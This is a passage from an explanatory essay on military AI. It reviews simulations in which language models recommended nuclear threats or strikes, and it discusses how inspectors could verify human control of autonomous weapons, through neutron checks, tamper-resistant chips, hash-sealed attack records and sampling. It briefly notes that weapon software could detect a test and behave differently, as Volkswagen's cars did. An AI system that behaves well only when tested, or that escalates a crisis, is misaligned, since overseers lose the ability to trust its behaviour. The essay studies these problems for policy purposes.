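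The gap between 2% and Payne's 95% exists partly because Jensen and colleagues counted single answers, while Payne counted whole games, which averaged about 31 decisions each. If every decision independently carried a 2% chance of a nuclear strike, about 47% of games of that length would include at least one. The rest of the gap probably comes from differences in the rules, the models and the way a crisis builds from turn to turn.

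Jensen and colleagues also asked every question five times. A model gave the same answer all five times for only 43% of the escalation prompts, and for 24% it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Recommendations also depended on which country the model was advising. On average across the models, nuclear threats and strikes made up 31% of recommendations for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Some of that difference may reflect real national policies rather than bias.

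A model's recommendation can even depend on the language used. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gives models nine rounds of scripted escalation and asks them to choose only the tenth move. According to Jensen and colleagues, the paper found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

In an earlier experiment, *The Prompt War*, Chupilkin (2025) collected 64,000 answers from GPT-4o mini on whether to order an invasion, on a scale from 0 to 100. Strong public support raised the score by about 26 points and good odds of victory by about 23. High civilian deaths lowered it less than any of the other drawbacks, such as military deaths or economic damage. The other models Chupilkin tried mostly responded to the same two factors, but their average scores ranged from 2 for GPT-4o to 39 for Claude Sonnet 3.5.

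### From a simulated leader to military use

We can learn little from these studies about escalation at machine speed. The simulations advanced in rounds rather than in real time, and even the deadlines in Payne's games were set in rounds. The software that steers an uncrewed boat is also usually very different from a chatbot, so a language model's tendency to make nuclear threats doesn't help predict whether that software will misinterpret a swerve.

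Armed forces also do not use language models as heads of state, the role these studies give them. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* makes this objection and argues that nuclear use will always depend on political decisions. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will remain in control of nuclear use. The objection is a good answer to anyone who treats Payne's 95% as a forecast.

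The studies are more relevant to the use of language models as advisers. An officer might ask a language model to list the options in a crisis or to summarise what an enemy seems to intend. If the model lists a nuclear threat among the ordinary options, or would have given different advice a minute later, the officer may never find out. The risk is larger when people have little time and no independent evidence, as in the experiments on automation bias.

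It is also unclear whether the models are more warlike than the people they would advise. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models and experts showed considerable overall agreement but also significant differences, and the models could be more aggressive. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, and their scenarios did not let the models ask for more information or consult an ally. They recommend testing whether a model's advice changes what people decide.

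## What inspectors could learn before a weapon is used

The two navies at the reef would both be safer if neither let its boats return fire without human approval. Each might accept such a rule if it could check that the other was keeping it. Verification means gathering and assessing evidence on whether a party is keeping an agreement. Inspectors can count missiles, but a boat that waits for an operator's approval looks the same as one that doesn't, so a limit on autonomy is much harder to verify than a limit on missiles.

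Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, points out that the same uncrewed weapon can attack under remote control or by itself, depending only on its control software. Suppose inspectors establish that a drone cannot attack without an operator's command. If a technician can install another version of the software in five minutes, that finding could be out of date soon after the inspectors leave. Altmann concludes that nobody can confirm in advance that an uncrewed weapon is unable to attack autonomously.

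### How neutrons told two missiles apart

Weapons that looked alike were also a problem for the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. The treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, including the Soviet SS-20, but allowed the outwardly similar SS-25, which could fly 10,500 kilometres. The SS-25 travelled in a sealed canister, and American negotiators worried that some canisters might contain an SS-20.

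The Soviet SS-20 missile carried three nuclear warheads and the SS-25 carried one. Warheads give off neutrons, some of which pass through the wall of the missile's canister, and three warheads produce a different pattern from one. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* describes how inspectors used this difference. In the summer of 1989, an American team took benchmark readings at one SS-20 base and one SS-25 base. On later visits, inspectors took readings outside each canister and compared them with the benchmark. If a reading differed by more than 50%, the Soviet side had to open the canister. Even when every reading matched, the inspectors could choose one canister at random to be opened.

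The treaty dealt with production in a similar way. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, up to 30 American inspectors could live beside the missile plant at Votkinsk but could not go inside. They weighed, measured and scanned the rail cars that came out. The second stage was 2.87 metres long on an SS-20 and 3.07 metres on an SS-25, so inspectors could tell them apart with a scan. Eight times a year, they could also look inside a canister.

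These checks let inspectors answer a narrow question while revealing little else. The result also stayed valid for a while, because adding two warheads to a missile takes more than a software update. Sandia Lab News reports that inspectors later used the same kind of neutron detector under two other nuclear treaties, START and New START.

Fujimoto and Benz (2026) argue in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that AI has no equivalent of the neutron reading, a physical measurement that experts on both sides can check against an agreed standard. Some researchers study a neural network's inner workings to try to predict what it will do, but Fujimoto and Benz judge that these methods cannot yet provide conclusive evidence. Better methods would not solve the problem of the technician with the laptop, because they would explain only the software that inspectors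 had received.

### When a state has reason to comply

A state has a reason to keep a rule if

p × C > G

where p is the chance that others detect a violation, C is the cost of being caught and G is the gain from cheating. If cheating is worth 10 and getting caught costs 50, the rule holds as long as p is above 20%. For a hidden software setting, p may be close to zero until the weapon fights. At a p of 1%, the cost of being caught would have to be more than 100 times the gain.

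Fast updates give the side that obeys the rule one advantage. A navy that discovers cheating could install its own autonomous software within days, so the cheater's lead might be short. A shorter lead reduces G, except in a surprise attack, when a few hours could matter a lot.

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, work out a fuller version of the inequality. Leaving out a discount for future gains, a state that could secretly develop a weapon will comply if

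[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λW − k

Here λ is the chance that one period of secret work produces the weapon, and τ is the chance that monitors detect the work if it has not yet succeeded. S is the value the deal creates by avoiding an arms race or a war, which is the most the other side can offer for compliance and later take away. W is the advantage of having the weapon over being caught and punished, and k is the cost of the work.

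With S = 10 and W = 30, monitors need only an 11% chance of detecting the work if it is slow and costs something (λ = 0.1, k = 1). They need 71% if it is faster (λ = 0.3), and 86% if it also costs nothing. Changing a weapon's software is fast and cheap, so monitors would need a high chance of detecting it. The required chance is probably higher than the formula implies, because the model assumes that everyone learns of a weapon as soon as it is finished, and a state that had secretly removed the human approval step would have little reason to announce it.

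The gain from cheating also depends on what the rule allows. Coe and Vaynman note that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a complete ban, because a few hidden weapons change the balance of power much less when the other side has a hundred than when it has none. Similarly, one hidden squadron of autonomous drones would matter less if both sides already had thousands of remote-controlled ones.

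### What else an inspection reveals

In Coe and Vaynman's model, an arms control deal is possible only if some level of monitoring reveals enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather exploit the information than keep the agreement. Coe and Vaynman use the second condition to explain why deals are rare. If inspections did no harm to the inspected side, the model implies that states could always reach a deal, because monitors with enough access would catch nearly all cheating and both sides would save the cost of an arms race.

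Iraq, for example, had suspended its programmes to develop weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors. The inspectors wanted to visit Saddam Hussein's palaces and the office that ran his personal security while the United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq had weapons to hide.

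Compliant states can also have embarrassing secrets. In the early 1930s, the British Admiralty opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed how low its stocks of war material were. During the INF talks, American officials first demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere", then decided they could not accept such visits to their own factories. The neutron readings and the checks at the factory gate made a deal possible because they reduced the monitoring needed to verify compliance to a level that did not endanger either side's security.

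Better technology can make this problem worse. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues that the information states use to monitor an agreement can also give them a military advantage. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies this argument to AI. Records of how a country uses its computing centres could reveal which of them do military work and how quickly the country could expand that work. The country would also have to consider what future AI might work out from data it hands over today.

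Daley draws on work by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who ask how easily outsiders can distinguish military from civilian uses of a technology, and how widely armed forces and industry use it. Fixed missile silos are easy to identify as military. A fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and the factory around it may be full of trade secrets. Inspectors need more access when uses are hard to distinguish, and that access reveals more secrets when the technology is widespread. Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons in the late 1970s ran into both problems. Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, because a spacecraft that can retrieve a satellite can also wreck one.

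Autonomous drones are also hard to inspect. Their target-recognition software closely resembles the software farmers use to count cattle from the air. An inspector who studied the military version closely enough to rule out an autonomous mode might also learn which vehicles it recognises, from what distance, and what camouflage defeats it.

### Inspecting the weapon

Inspectors could start with visible hardware, such as bomb bays, machine guns and the attachment points under a wing. These features show that an aircraft can carry weapons, and photographs of them reveal little secret information. Altmann writes that inspectors could look for them if states banned all armed uncrewed vehicles. But around 40 countries already own armed drones and are unlikely to give them up. Small drones can also carry a grenade on an improvised mount that a soldier attaches just before take-off.

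Inspectors can learn much less about autonomy from visible hardware, because a pilot and a targeting program can use the same camera. One useful exception is a weapon with neither a radio receiver nor a cable, which cannot take orders in flight, so nobody can call off its attack. But a radio does not prove that the weapon waits for orders.

Source code, the text that programmers write, could reveal far more. The step that requires an operator's approval is probably a few lines of ordinary code, which an expert could find and read. The part that recognises targets would be much harder to assess, since a neural network consists of thousands or millions of numbers that have no obvious meaning individually. Altmann expects armed forces to reject code inspections as much too intrusive. The owner could also show inspectors one version of the code and run a different version on the weapon.

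Inspectors could test a drone on a range by putting empty vehicles in a field, launching the drone, cutting its radio link and watching what it does. If it picks out a vehicle and dives at it without any command, it can attack autonomously. If it flies home, the inspectors have learned only that it does so with this version of the software under these conditions. The software could also be written to recognize a test, as it was in Volkswagen's diesel cars, which passed emissions tests for years by reducing pollution only when they detected one.

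If inspectors picked drones at random and without notice, the owner would find it harder to prepare a special one for the test, but this would not help if the owner stored every drone with harmless software and planned to update them all in a crisis. Range tests also reveal a lot about a drone, including how far away it can recognise a tank and how it copes with jamming. States have accepted a milder measure under the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, now defunct, and the Vienna Document, which is still valid. Both let foreign observers watch military exercises. Altmann wants a treaty on autonomous weapons to include the same obligation. Observers might notice one operator apparently controlling fifty drones, but an army could keep its autonomous mode switched off until a war.

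### Declarations and tamper-resistant chips

Governments could also declare what their factories make. Under the European agreements, governments exchanged photographs of each type of weapon and, for tanks, the unladen weight and the calibre of the main gun. Altmann suggests adding the size of remote-controlled weapons. Such declarations show which weapons a force has but not how their software works. A declaration can be false, but it gives inspectors a claim they can disprove, for example by finding an undeclared drone on a runway.

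Inspectors at the factory gate could check declarations for large aircraft or warships, but small drones would be harder to check this way. Ukrainian officials say the country produced about 6,000 a day in 2024, many of them in small workshops. At Votkinsk, by contrast, a resident team watched one plant and opened eight canisters a year. A drone may also leave the factory without its approval step, because the army can install the software later.

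A tamper-resistant chip would keep a drone from running unapproved software updates. When the drone starts, the chip would compute a digital fingerprint of the control program, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program. The chip would run only programs whose fingerprints were on an approved list. Inspectors could later get a signed record of what the chip had run, without reading the program.

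Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, develop a related idea for powerful AI chips and include military AI among its uses. Much of their analysis is about whether countries could trust such a chip, since a country that helped design it might have hidden a way to disable it. People have long suspected the US National Security Agency of deliberately weakening two encryption standards. One remedy is for two rival blocs to each supply a security processor, and for the device to lock if the processors' outputs differ.

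Aarne and Petrie also suggest taking apart about one in every 1,000 finished devices. If someone had secretly altered 1,000 devices, this would give a 63% chance of catching at least one. With 100 altered devices, the chance falls to about 10%, though 100 drones could still do a lot of damage.

Even a perfect chip would prove only that the drone ran an approved program. Somebody would still have to examine that program beforehand and confirm that it needs an operator's command. Armies may also refuse to put a chip that a rival helped design into a weapon they would use against that rival. A determined owner could also replace the board. Inspectors can return to a computer in a data centre to look for signs of tampering, but an attack drone usually destroys the evidence when it explodes.

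### Why checks on frontier AI miss small weapons

Most recent research on verifying AI agreements is about the largest models, which companies train in huge data centres. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent kinds of check. Three still need a good deal of research: security features in the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure electricity use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspections of data centres as usable now, but notes that they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

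Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. A program that recognises vehicles needs far less computing. As a rough guess, a team might train one on eight chips in a week, which is 1,344 chip-hours. Two thousand chips running for two months would provide 2.88 million chip-hours, more than 2,000 times as many. The eight chips would draw about eight kilowatts, roughly as much as a large electric cooker.

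Finding that amount of computing from outside is nearly impossible. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than ten megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. It cites the research group Epoch AI, which focused on large sites and located facilities with about 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. Such an agreement would involve controlling known chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the amount of computing needed for a violation shrinks.

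In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest that an agreement could exempt data centres with only a few AI chips. They warn that several medium-sized sites might be used together on one large model, so inspectors may have to monitor relatively small sites, though their example of a small-to-medium site has 5,000 chips.

After training, the program runs on the weapon. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer graphics chips and ordinary processors out of their analysis, but a cheap drone is likely to use one of these. Controlling such chips would mean tracking parts that also go into game consoles, cars and phones. Companies already draw a line at on-board computing. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* reports that OpenAI's national security chief defended the company's Pentagon agreement by saying it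 allows only cloud-based use. She said autonomous systems need to run their models on the device.

Monitoring large data centres is more relevant to decision-support systems. A language model that ranks targets for a headquarters may well run in one. Inspectors could confirm that the centre exists and perhaps measure how heavily its chips are used. To learn whether the model was choosing targets or planning fuel deliveries, they would need to see what officers asked it, and an army would be very unlikely to show that to a rival.

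### Two centuries of arms control treaties

*What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, by Wan, Tefera and colleagues at Uppsala University in Sweden, examines how often states accept outside checks. Despite its title, it covers 128 arms control agreements dating from 1817 to 2021. Nearly 40% had no oversight. In the others, oversight ranged from states raising concerns with each other, to reporting on themselves, to submitting to verification by others.

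States concluded 17 new agreements with the highest level of verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. One of those two was New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons and expired in February 2026 without a successor. The INF Treaty had already ended in 2019.

The 40% figure is less alarming than it sounds because it includes agreements made before satellites or international inspectors existed. The top category is also applied loosely. Wan and colleagues define it by an independent body's access, but they include the INF Treaty, whose inspectors worked for the other party. They also include the SALT talks of the 1970s, although Coe and Vaynman report that SALT I relied on each side's own satellites. Still, reclassifying a few treaties would not explain the fall from 17 to none. That count covers only new agreements, and some older inspections continue,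 including those under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

A companion analysis, *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026), scored the verification rules of 31 agreements from 0 to 100. The score reflects how many kinds of check an agreement includes, how deep inspectors' access goes and whether inspections happen automatically.

| Agreement | Main subject | Score |
|---|---|---|
| START I | American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons | 59 |
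| New START | American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons | 57 |
| INF Treaty | American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles | 54 |
| 2015 Iran nuclear deal | Iran's nuclear programme | 49 |
| Open Skies | Observation flights over members' territory | 36 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Biological weapons | 19 |
| Seabed Treaty | Nuclear weapons on the ocean floor | 14 |

The researchers chose the weights themselves, so small differences between scores mean little. Agreements on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, though biological weapons are an exception. They conclude that politics explains such exceptions better than danger does. Washington and Moscow each wanted strict checks on the other and had the power to insist on them. Talks among many countries have produced weaker checks, even for equally dangerous weapons. This is discouraging for a global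 rule on autonomous weapons, and somewhat less so for a deal between two rivals.

The Uppsala team that counted the treaties believes inspections require mutual trust at a time when both sides feel vulnerable, while Coe and Vaynman argue that good enough monitoring removes the need for trust. The INF talks give some support to both views. Soviet leaders accepted inspections after deciding that their generals were mostly hiding waste and incompetence, and that foreign inspectors would do little harm to Soviet military power. They had changed their minds about the harm inspections would do, but they had also become more willing to deal with Washington.

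### Rules that are easier to check

The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence called arms control of AI-enabled weapons "currently technically unverifiable". Altmann, who quotes the commission, notes that it also recommended looking for ways to verify future agreements. The commission's description is close to right for a rule that simply bans autonomous modes, if inspectors have to check before anyone uses the weapon. It is too sweeping for military AI as a whole, because states can choose what to limit.

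The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s limited the size and number of large warships and the calibre of their guns. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could do most of the checking. The British Admiralty accepted that small violations of the tonnage limits would go unnoticed, because such violations would hardly matter. The great powers also discussed limits on aircraft but never agreed on any, partly because factories could switch too easily from civilian to military planes.

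Some of the limits that the ICRC wants on autonomous weapons have physical counterparts that inspectors could check:

| Rule | What inspectors could check | How a state could get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum weight or size | The weapon, with a scale and a tape measure | Building many small weapons instead of a few large ones |
| Maximum flight time or range | The battery or fuel tank, and flights at exercises | Fitting a bigger battery later |
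| Radars as the only targets | Whether the weapon has a radio seeker and no camera | Adding a camera, or attacking civilian radars |
| Maximum number of strikes | How many munitions the weapon can carry | Reloading, or launching more weapons |

These rules limit what can go wrong if nobody approved an attack, although they can't prove that somebody did. A drone that flies at 20 metres a second on a ten-minute battery can travel at most 12 kilometres from its launch point, and the user's judgement about who is in the area will be at most ten minutes old when it strikes. With a two-hour battery, that judgement could be two hours old. Breaking the rule would mean changing hardware on many weapons, which takes longer than a software update and is more likely to leave traces. That raises p in the compliance inequality.

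Rules like these also apply to remote-controlled weapons that nobody objects to. Coe and Vaynman describe an extreme version of this problem. The great powers between the wars could have banned all motor vehicles, civilian and military, and spies could have checked the ban easily, but no country would have given up its lorries. A limit on battery size would be far less restrictive, though an army that depends on long-range drones may still find it unacceptable.

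*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, 2025) would instead define AI weapons by how they behave. That definition is closer to what people worry about, and it could work well in a country's own rules, since a government can test its own weapons. But as a basis for international inspection, it has the same problem as a ban on autonomous modes.

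How much uncertainty to accept is a political decision. Daley recounts that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Neither number was based on seismology. The treaty they signed that year banned all nuclear tests except underground ones, which were the hardest to check.

The navies at the reef could similarly ban missiles on uncrewed ships, whose launchers are often large enough to photograph, and leave the boats' guns unrestricted, because inspectors cannot see the guns' control settings. Under that ban, A's uncrewed ship could not have killed the crew of B's battery. Neither navy would know in advance whether the other's guns fired only on an operator's command, but sealed records of each attack might let inspectors find out later.

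## Checking for human control after an attack

Inspectors cannot confirm in advance that a drone will wait for an operator's order, because a technician can change its software after an inspection. They may still be able to find out months later whether an operator ordered a particular attack. *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) proposes a treaty centered on that question. Gubrud and Altmann belong to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scholars who want to ban autonomous weapons.

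The proposed treaty would require a person to select every target of an uncrewed weapon and order every attack, and each state would keep sealed records to prove this. An international body would check some of those records. Weapons that intercept incoming missiles or shells could fire by themselves when people have no time to respond, but only under supervision and to protect vehicles or places with people in them.

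### What the control station and the weapon record

Suppose the two navies at the reef have signed this treaty, and an operator ashore orders A's boat to fire at B's. The control station records what the operator sees on the screen, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, and every command. It also records the identities of the operator and the responsible commander, who carry physical keys that the weapon needs to work. The recording runs from just before the operator selects the target until shortly after the order to fire. The boat separately records the moment its gun fires and data from its own systems.

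Navy A keeps both recordings. A device next to each recorder stores only the time and a short code computed from the recording. Gubrud and Altmann call this device a "glass box", because anyone could examine the design of its hardware and software. With invented times, one attack would go like this:

| Time | Control station | Boat |
|---|---|---|
| 14:05:10 | The operator selects B's boat as the target | The camera sends video to the operator |
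| 14:05:14 | The operator orders the gun to fire, and the glass box stores the time | |
| 14:05:15 | | The gun fires, and the boat's glass box stores the time and a code for the boat's data |
| 14:05:16 | The glass box computes the code for the station's recording and sends it to the boat | The boat's glass box stores the station's code |

The order came a second before the shot, so it could have caused the shot. If the gun had fired at 14:05:13, the operator could not have been responsible. The station's code in the boat's glass box also shows that the station and the boat had a working radio link at about the time of the attack.

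This comparison works only if the two clocks agree. An ordinary quartz clock can drift by a second or more in a day, enough to reverse the order of events in the table, so the boxes would have to synchronise their clocks before each mission.

Inspectors would visit from time to time to check the glass boxes and copy the codes. Altmann later suggested that a national server could also send the codes to the treaty body, so that it would get them more often. The body would ask for the full recordings only once they no longer mattered to the fighting, which Altmann expects would be months later, but probably not much more than a year. It could pick attacks at random or ask about a suspicious one.

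Navy A could also open its recording sooner, for example if B accused it of starting the fight. B could then ask the treaty body whether the recording matched the code.

### How a hash seals a recording

The code is a hash, the same kind of digital fingerprint that a tamper-resistant chip could use to recognise approved software. A hash function turns any file, from a single word to hours of video, into a code of fixed length. The widely used SHA-256 function always produces 64 characters. Its code for "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and its code for "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Changing one pixel in the operator's video would change the code just as completely.

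Nobody has publicly shown a practical way to work back from a SHA-256 code to an unknown video, or to make a second file with the same code. If the treaty body has held a recording's code since March and receives the recording in December, it can therefore tell whether the navy has edited it since March. Until then, the treaty body learns nothing about what the boat's camera can see.

Each code in the treaty body's database comes with a time, so an enemy who stole the database could count a navy's attacks and see when they happened. Gubrud and Altmann are therefore too optimistic when they write that anyone who broke in would find only "strings of gibberish". Collecting the codes a few weeks late would make a theft less useful, but it would also give a dishonest navy more time to tamper with its glass boxes.

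### How many attacks to check

The treaty body does not need to examine every attack. If a share f of attacks broke the rule and inspectors check n attacks at random, the chance of finding at least one violation is

1 − (1 − f)^n

Each check misses with probability 1 − f, so all n checks miss with probability (1 − f)^n. The table gives the number of checks needed.

| Share of attacks that broke the rule | Checks for a 50% chance | Checks for a 95% chance | Checks for a 99% chance |
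|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 14 | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 69 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

For a 95% chance, the number of checks is roughly 3 divided by f. It hardly depends on the total number of attacks, so 300 checks work about as well for a million attacks as for ten thousand. If each check takes an hour, one expert could do 300 in less than two months.

Rare violations are much harder to find. If a state broke the rule in 1,000 out of a million attacks, 300 checks would have only a 26% chance of detecting a violation. By the earlier inequality, p × C > G, that chance would deter the state only if its loss from getting caught were about four times its gain from breaking the rule.

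Cheating is also likely to be concentrated where speed matters most. Suppose an army makes 100,000 drone attacks in a year and lets software choose the target in 500 of them, all during a three-day battle with 5,000 attacks. Twenty-nine random checks across the year would have about a 14% chance of finding a violation. If inspectors suspected that battle and took all 29 checks from it, the chance would be 95%. The treaty body therefore needs both a quota of random checks and the right to investigate suspicious events. *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* (Gubrud, 2014) mentions both.

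The formula assumes that inspectors always recognise a violation when they see its record. If they recognise only one in five, they need about 1,500 checks, instead of 299, for a 95% chance of catching an army that breaks the rule 1% of the time. Honest mistakes can also look like violations. If equipment faults spoil 2% of records, 300 checks will turn up about six incomplete ones even in an army that obeys the rule, so the treaty would have to specify how many are allowed.

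### False records and missing records

A hash can prove that nobody altered a recording after it was hashed, but not that the recording shows what really happened. A navy could let software choose the target and give the order while feeding the recorder a prepared video of an operator's hands, and the video would still pass the hash check.

The scheme makes such a fraud harder. The glass box stores the code within seconds, so a navy can't wait to see which attacks attract suspicion and then fake only those records. But videos of hands on a console look much alike, and a navy could film hundreds in advance. Gubrud and Altmann acknowledge that proving a particular person gave a command is difficult. They would also require national laws that oblige soldiers to report violations and refuse to take part in them. A fraud across a whole fleet would need many people to keep quiet, but a small unit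 might keep one secret.

A real operator who approves everything without thinking is an even harder case, because the recording is genuine. The recording would at least show how long the operator had to decide and what was on the screen. If inspectors found dozens of approvals in a row, each made in 20 seconds with only a name and a score to go on, they would have evidence that nobody has for Gaza. But automation bias can also affect an operator who watches clear video for two minutes. No recording can show whether that operator exercised any judgement, and there is no fix for this.

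Gubrud and Altmann's proposed treaty would set a strict standard. An operator might have to take one deliberate action to select a target and another to fire. The commander would have to hold fire unless they had enough information to judge the attack "without relying on machine assessment". Taken literally, that would rule out approving a target because software such as Maven recommended it, so armies that have built their targeting around such software are unlikely to accept it. The treaty would also require records only for uncrewed weapons, so it would not require one when a person fires an ordinary howitzer at a target that software recommended.

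Random checks cannot find an attack that isn't on the list. The proposed solution is to register every remotely operated weapon and inspect its glass box. If a registered boat fires without an order, its box will record a shot with no matching code from a control station. An unregistered boat leaves no trace in the system, but its victims may know when and where it attacked, and the treaty body could then look for a matching code. Altmann also suggests collecting witness accounts and searching the internet. Registering small drones would be a huge task because small workshops make so many of them, and an army could easily hide a few hundred.

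Many of these drones destroy themselves when they attack, along with any glass box on board. Altmann proposes that the drone send its data to the control station just before it strikes, and that the station compute and store both codes. This preserves the record but removes an independent check, because both codes now come from equipment in the same room. Anyone who can fake the operator's video there can probably fake the drone's data too. Altmann writes that the rules for such weapons still need working out.

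Jamming could defeat the scheme even if everyone is honest. If a drone loses its link and then finishes an attack that an operator ordered, it can't send its last data to the station, and the record looks much like that of an autonomous attack. In a war like the one in Ukraine, this could happen so often that missing data would hardly count as evidence of an autonomous attack.

Neither Gubrud and Altmann's paper nor Altmann's later article proposes a fix for jamming. The station and drone could exchange codes as soon as the operator selects the target, while the link still works. That exchange would prove that a person had selected a target, but not that the drone hit the same one. The treaty would also need to limit how long a drone may continue after losing contact.

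Even a perfect check happens only after the attack, and a state planning a surprise attack might expect to win the war before anyone asks for its recordings. Gubrud judged in 2014 that no government would think the "uncertain and hypothetical military benefits" of cheating worth the risk. Those benefits are less hypothetical now that partial autonomy has reportedly made Ukrainian drones much more likely to hit their targets.

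### Evidence that does not depend on the attacker

A state that refuses to sign a treaty or hides its records will still leave some evidence on the battlefield. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, argues that arms control should focus on this evidence, because a simple autonomous weapon doesn't need the rare materials that reveal a nuclear programme. Kallenborn expects such checks to discourage the worst uses of autonomous weapons, but not to stop the weapons entirely.

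The speed of a shot is one clue to whether a person ordered it. People need about a quarter of a second to react to a flash of light, and much longer to recognise a vehicle and decide to shoot at it. If a gun fires a tenth of a second after a boat comes round a headland, software probably fired it. But an operator may have been tracking the boat for minutes through another drone's camera and given the order in advance. At the reef, A's boat fired two seconds after its software detected an attack, and an alert operator might have fired as quickly. A cheating navy could also program a delay of a few seconds, although it would lose some of the speed that made autonomy attractive.

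Another clue is an attack by more drones than the available operators could direct. If 300 drones struck 300 moving lorries within a minute, an army that assigned each drone a full crew of three to six would need 900 to 1,800 people. A large army might have that many nearby, so investigators would need some idea of how many crews were in the area. An attack on 300 buildings would be weaker evidence because, as Kallenborn points out, drones can follow routes that people programmed beforehand. If the drones changed course together when lorries scattered, that would be stronger evidence that they were selecting targets themselves.

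Investigators can also take apart drones that crash or fail to explode. They may find flight logs, images and video, and they can trace the components. Kallenborn considers the lack of any means of receiving commands strong evidence that a drone operated autonomously. An AI chip is much weaker evidence, because a remotely piloted drone can use one to hold its aim, but the lack of one is good evidence that the drone could not choose targets. Militaries may encrypt a drone's data or design it to self-destruct to prevent this kind of examination.

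Kallenborn's test for a missing receiver is not enough to show that a drone was an autonomous weapon, because a person may have chosen the target before launch, as the crew of a cruise missile does. Investigators therefore need evidence of how the target was chosen as well as evidence that the drone had no link.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known claim that an autonomous weapon attacked people is based on a few sentences in the UN's *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021). In March 2020, with Turkish support, forces loyal to the government in Tripoli began an offensive against Khalifa Haftar's forces. According to the panel, Haftar's supply convoys and retreating troops were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by armed drones "or" by lethal autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2. The panel added that these weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data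 connectivity" with an operator.

The word "or" leaves open which weapon carried out any given attack, and Turkey had also supplied larger, remotely piloted drones. A weapon programmed to work without a link to an operator may also have had one during a particular attack. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) notes that the panel did not say for certain that unsupervised weapons had killed anyone.

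Some coverage went further than the panel. Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reprints an article from The Verge, which reported that Haftar's forces had "suffered significant casualties" in these attacks. The panel appears to have used that phrase for losses of Pantsir air-defence systems, not soldiers. In the same article, Kallenborn thought the panel had heavily implied that the Kargu-2 used machine learning in the attack. Jack McDonald, a lecturer in war studies at King's College London, replied that the drone could work autonomously but that nobody necessarily knew whether it had. He also noted that the fighting involved howitzers and long-range missiles, which makes it hard to attribute deaths to any one weapon.

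The panel's job was to monitor UN sanctions, including an arms embargo. It listed Turkey's transfer of the Kargu-2 as a violation, which it could establish without knowing how the drone chose its targets. The pandemic restricted the panel's travel, and it reached Libya only in late November 2020, eight months after the offensive began. *Un drone suicide autonome a-t-il tué de sa propre initiative en Libye*, published by the French military affairs site Theatrum Belli, objects that without sensors to intercept the drones' radio signals, it is hard to see how anyone could tell that they were fully autonomous.

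Turkish military officials told Gürcan (2021), writing for Al-Monitor, that the Kargu-2 had flown to target areas by itself in Libya but that operators had then decided whether to strike. The head of STM, the drone's manufacturer, said an operator had to press a button and could cancel the attack, according to EurAsian Times. STM had nevertheless advertised software that could "effectively respond" to vehicles and people. *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, published by the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), warns that such marketing is often about as credible as a government's denial, and that even taking a drone apart won't always reveal what it can do.

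Sealed records, if they had existed and were genuine, could have shown whether operators in Libya selected targets and whether each drone had a working link. But a government accused of breaking a UN arms embargo would have had little reason to install glass boxes on the weapons it was secretly supplying. Libyan forces may also have operated some of the drones, so the treaty would have to specify who must keep the records when one country supplies a weapon and another force uses it.

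### Drones recovered in Ukraine

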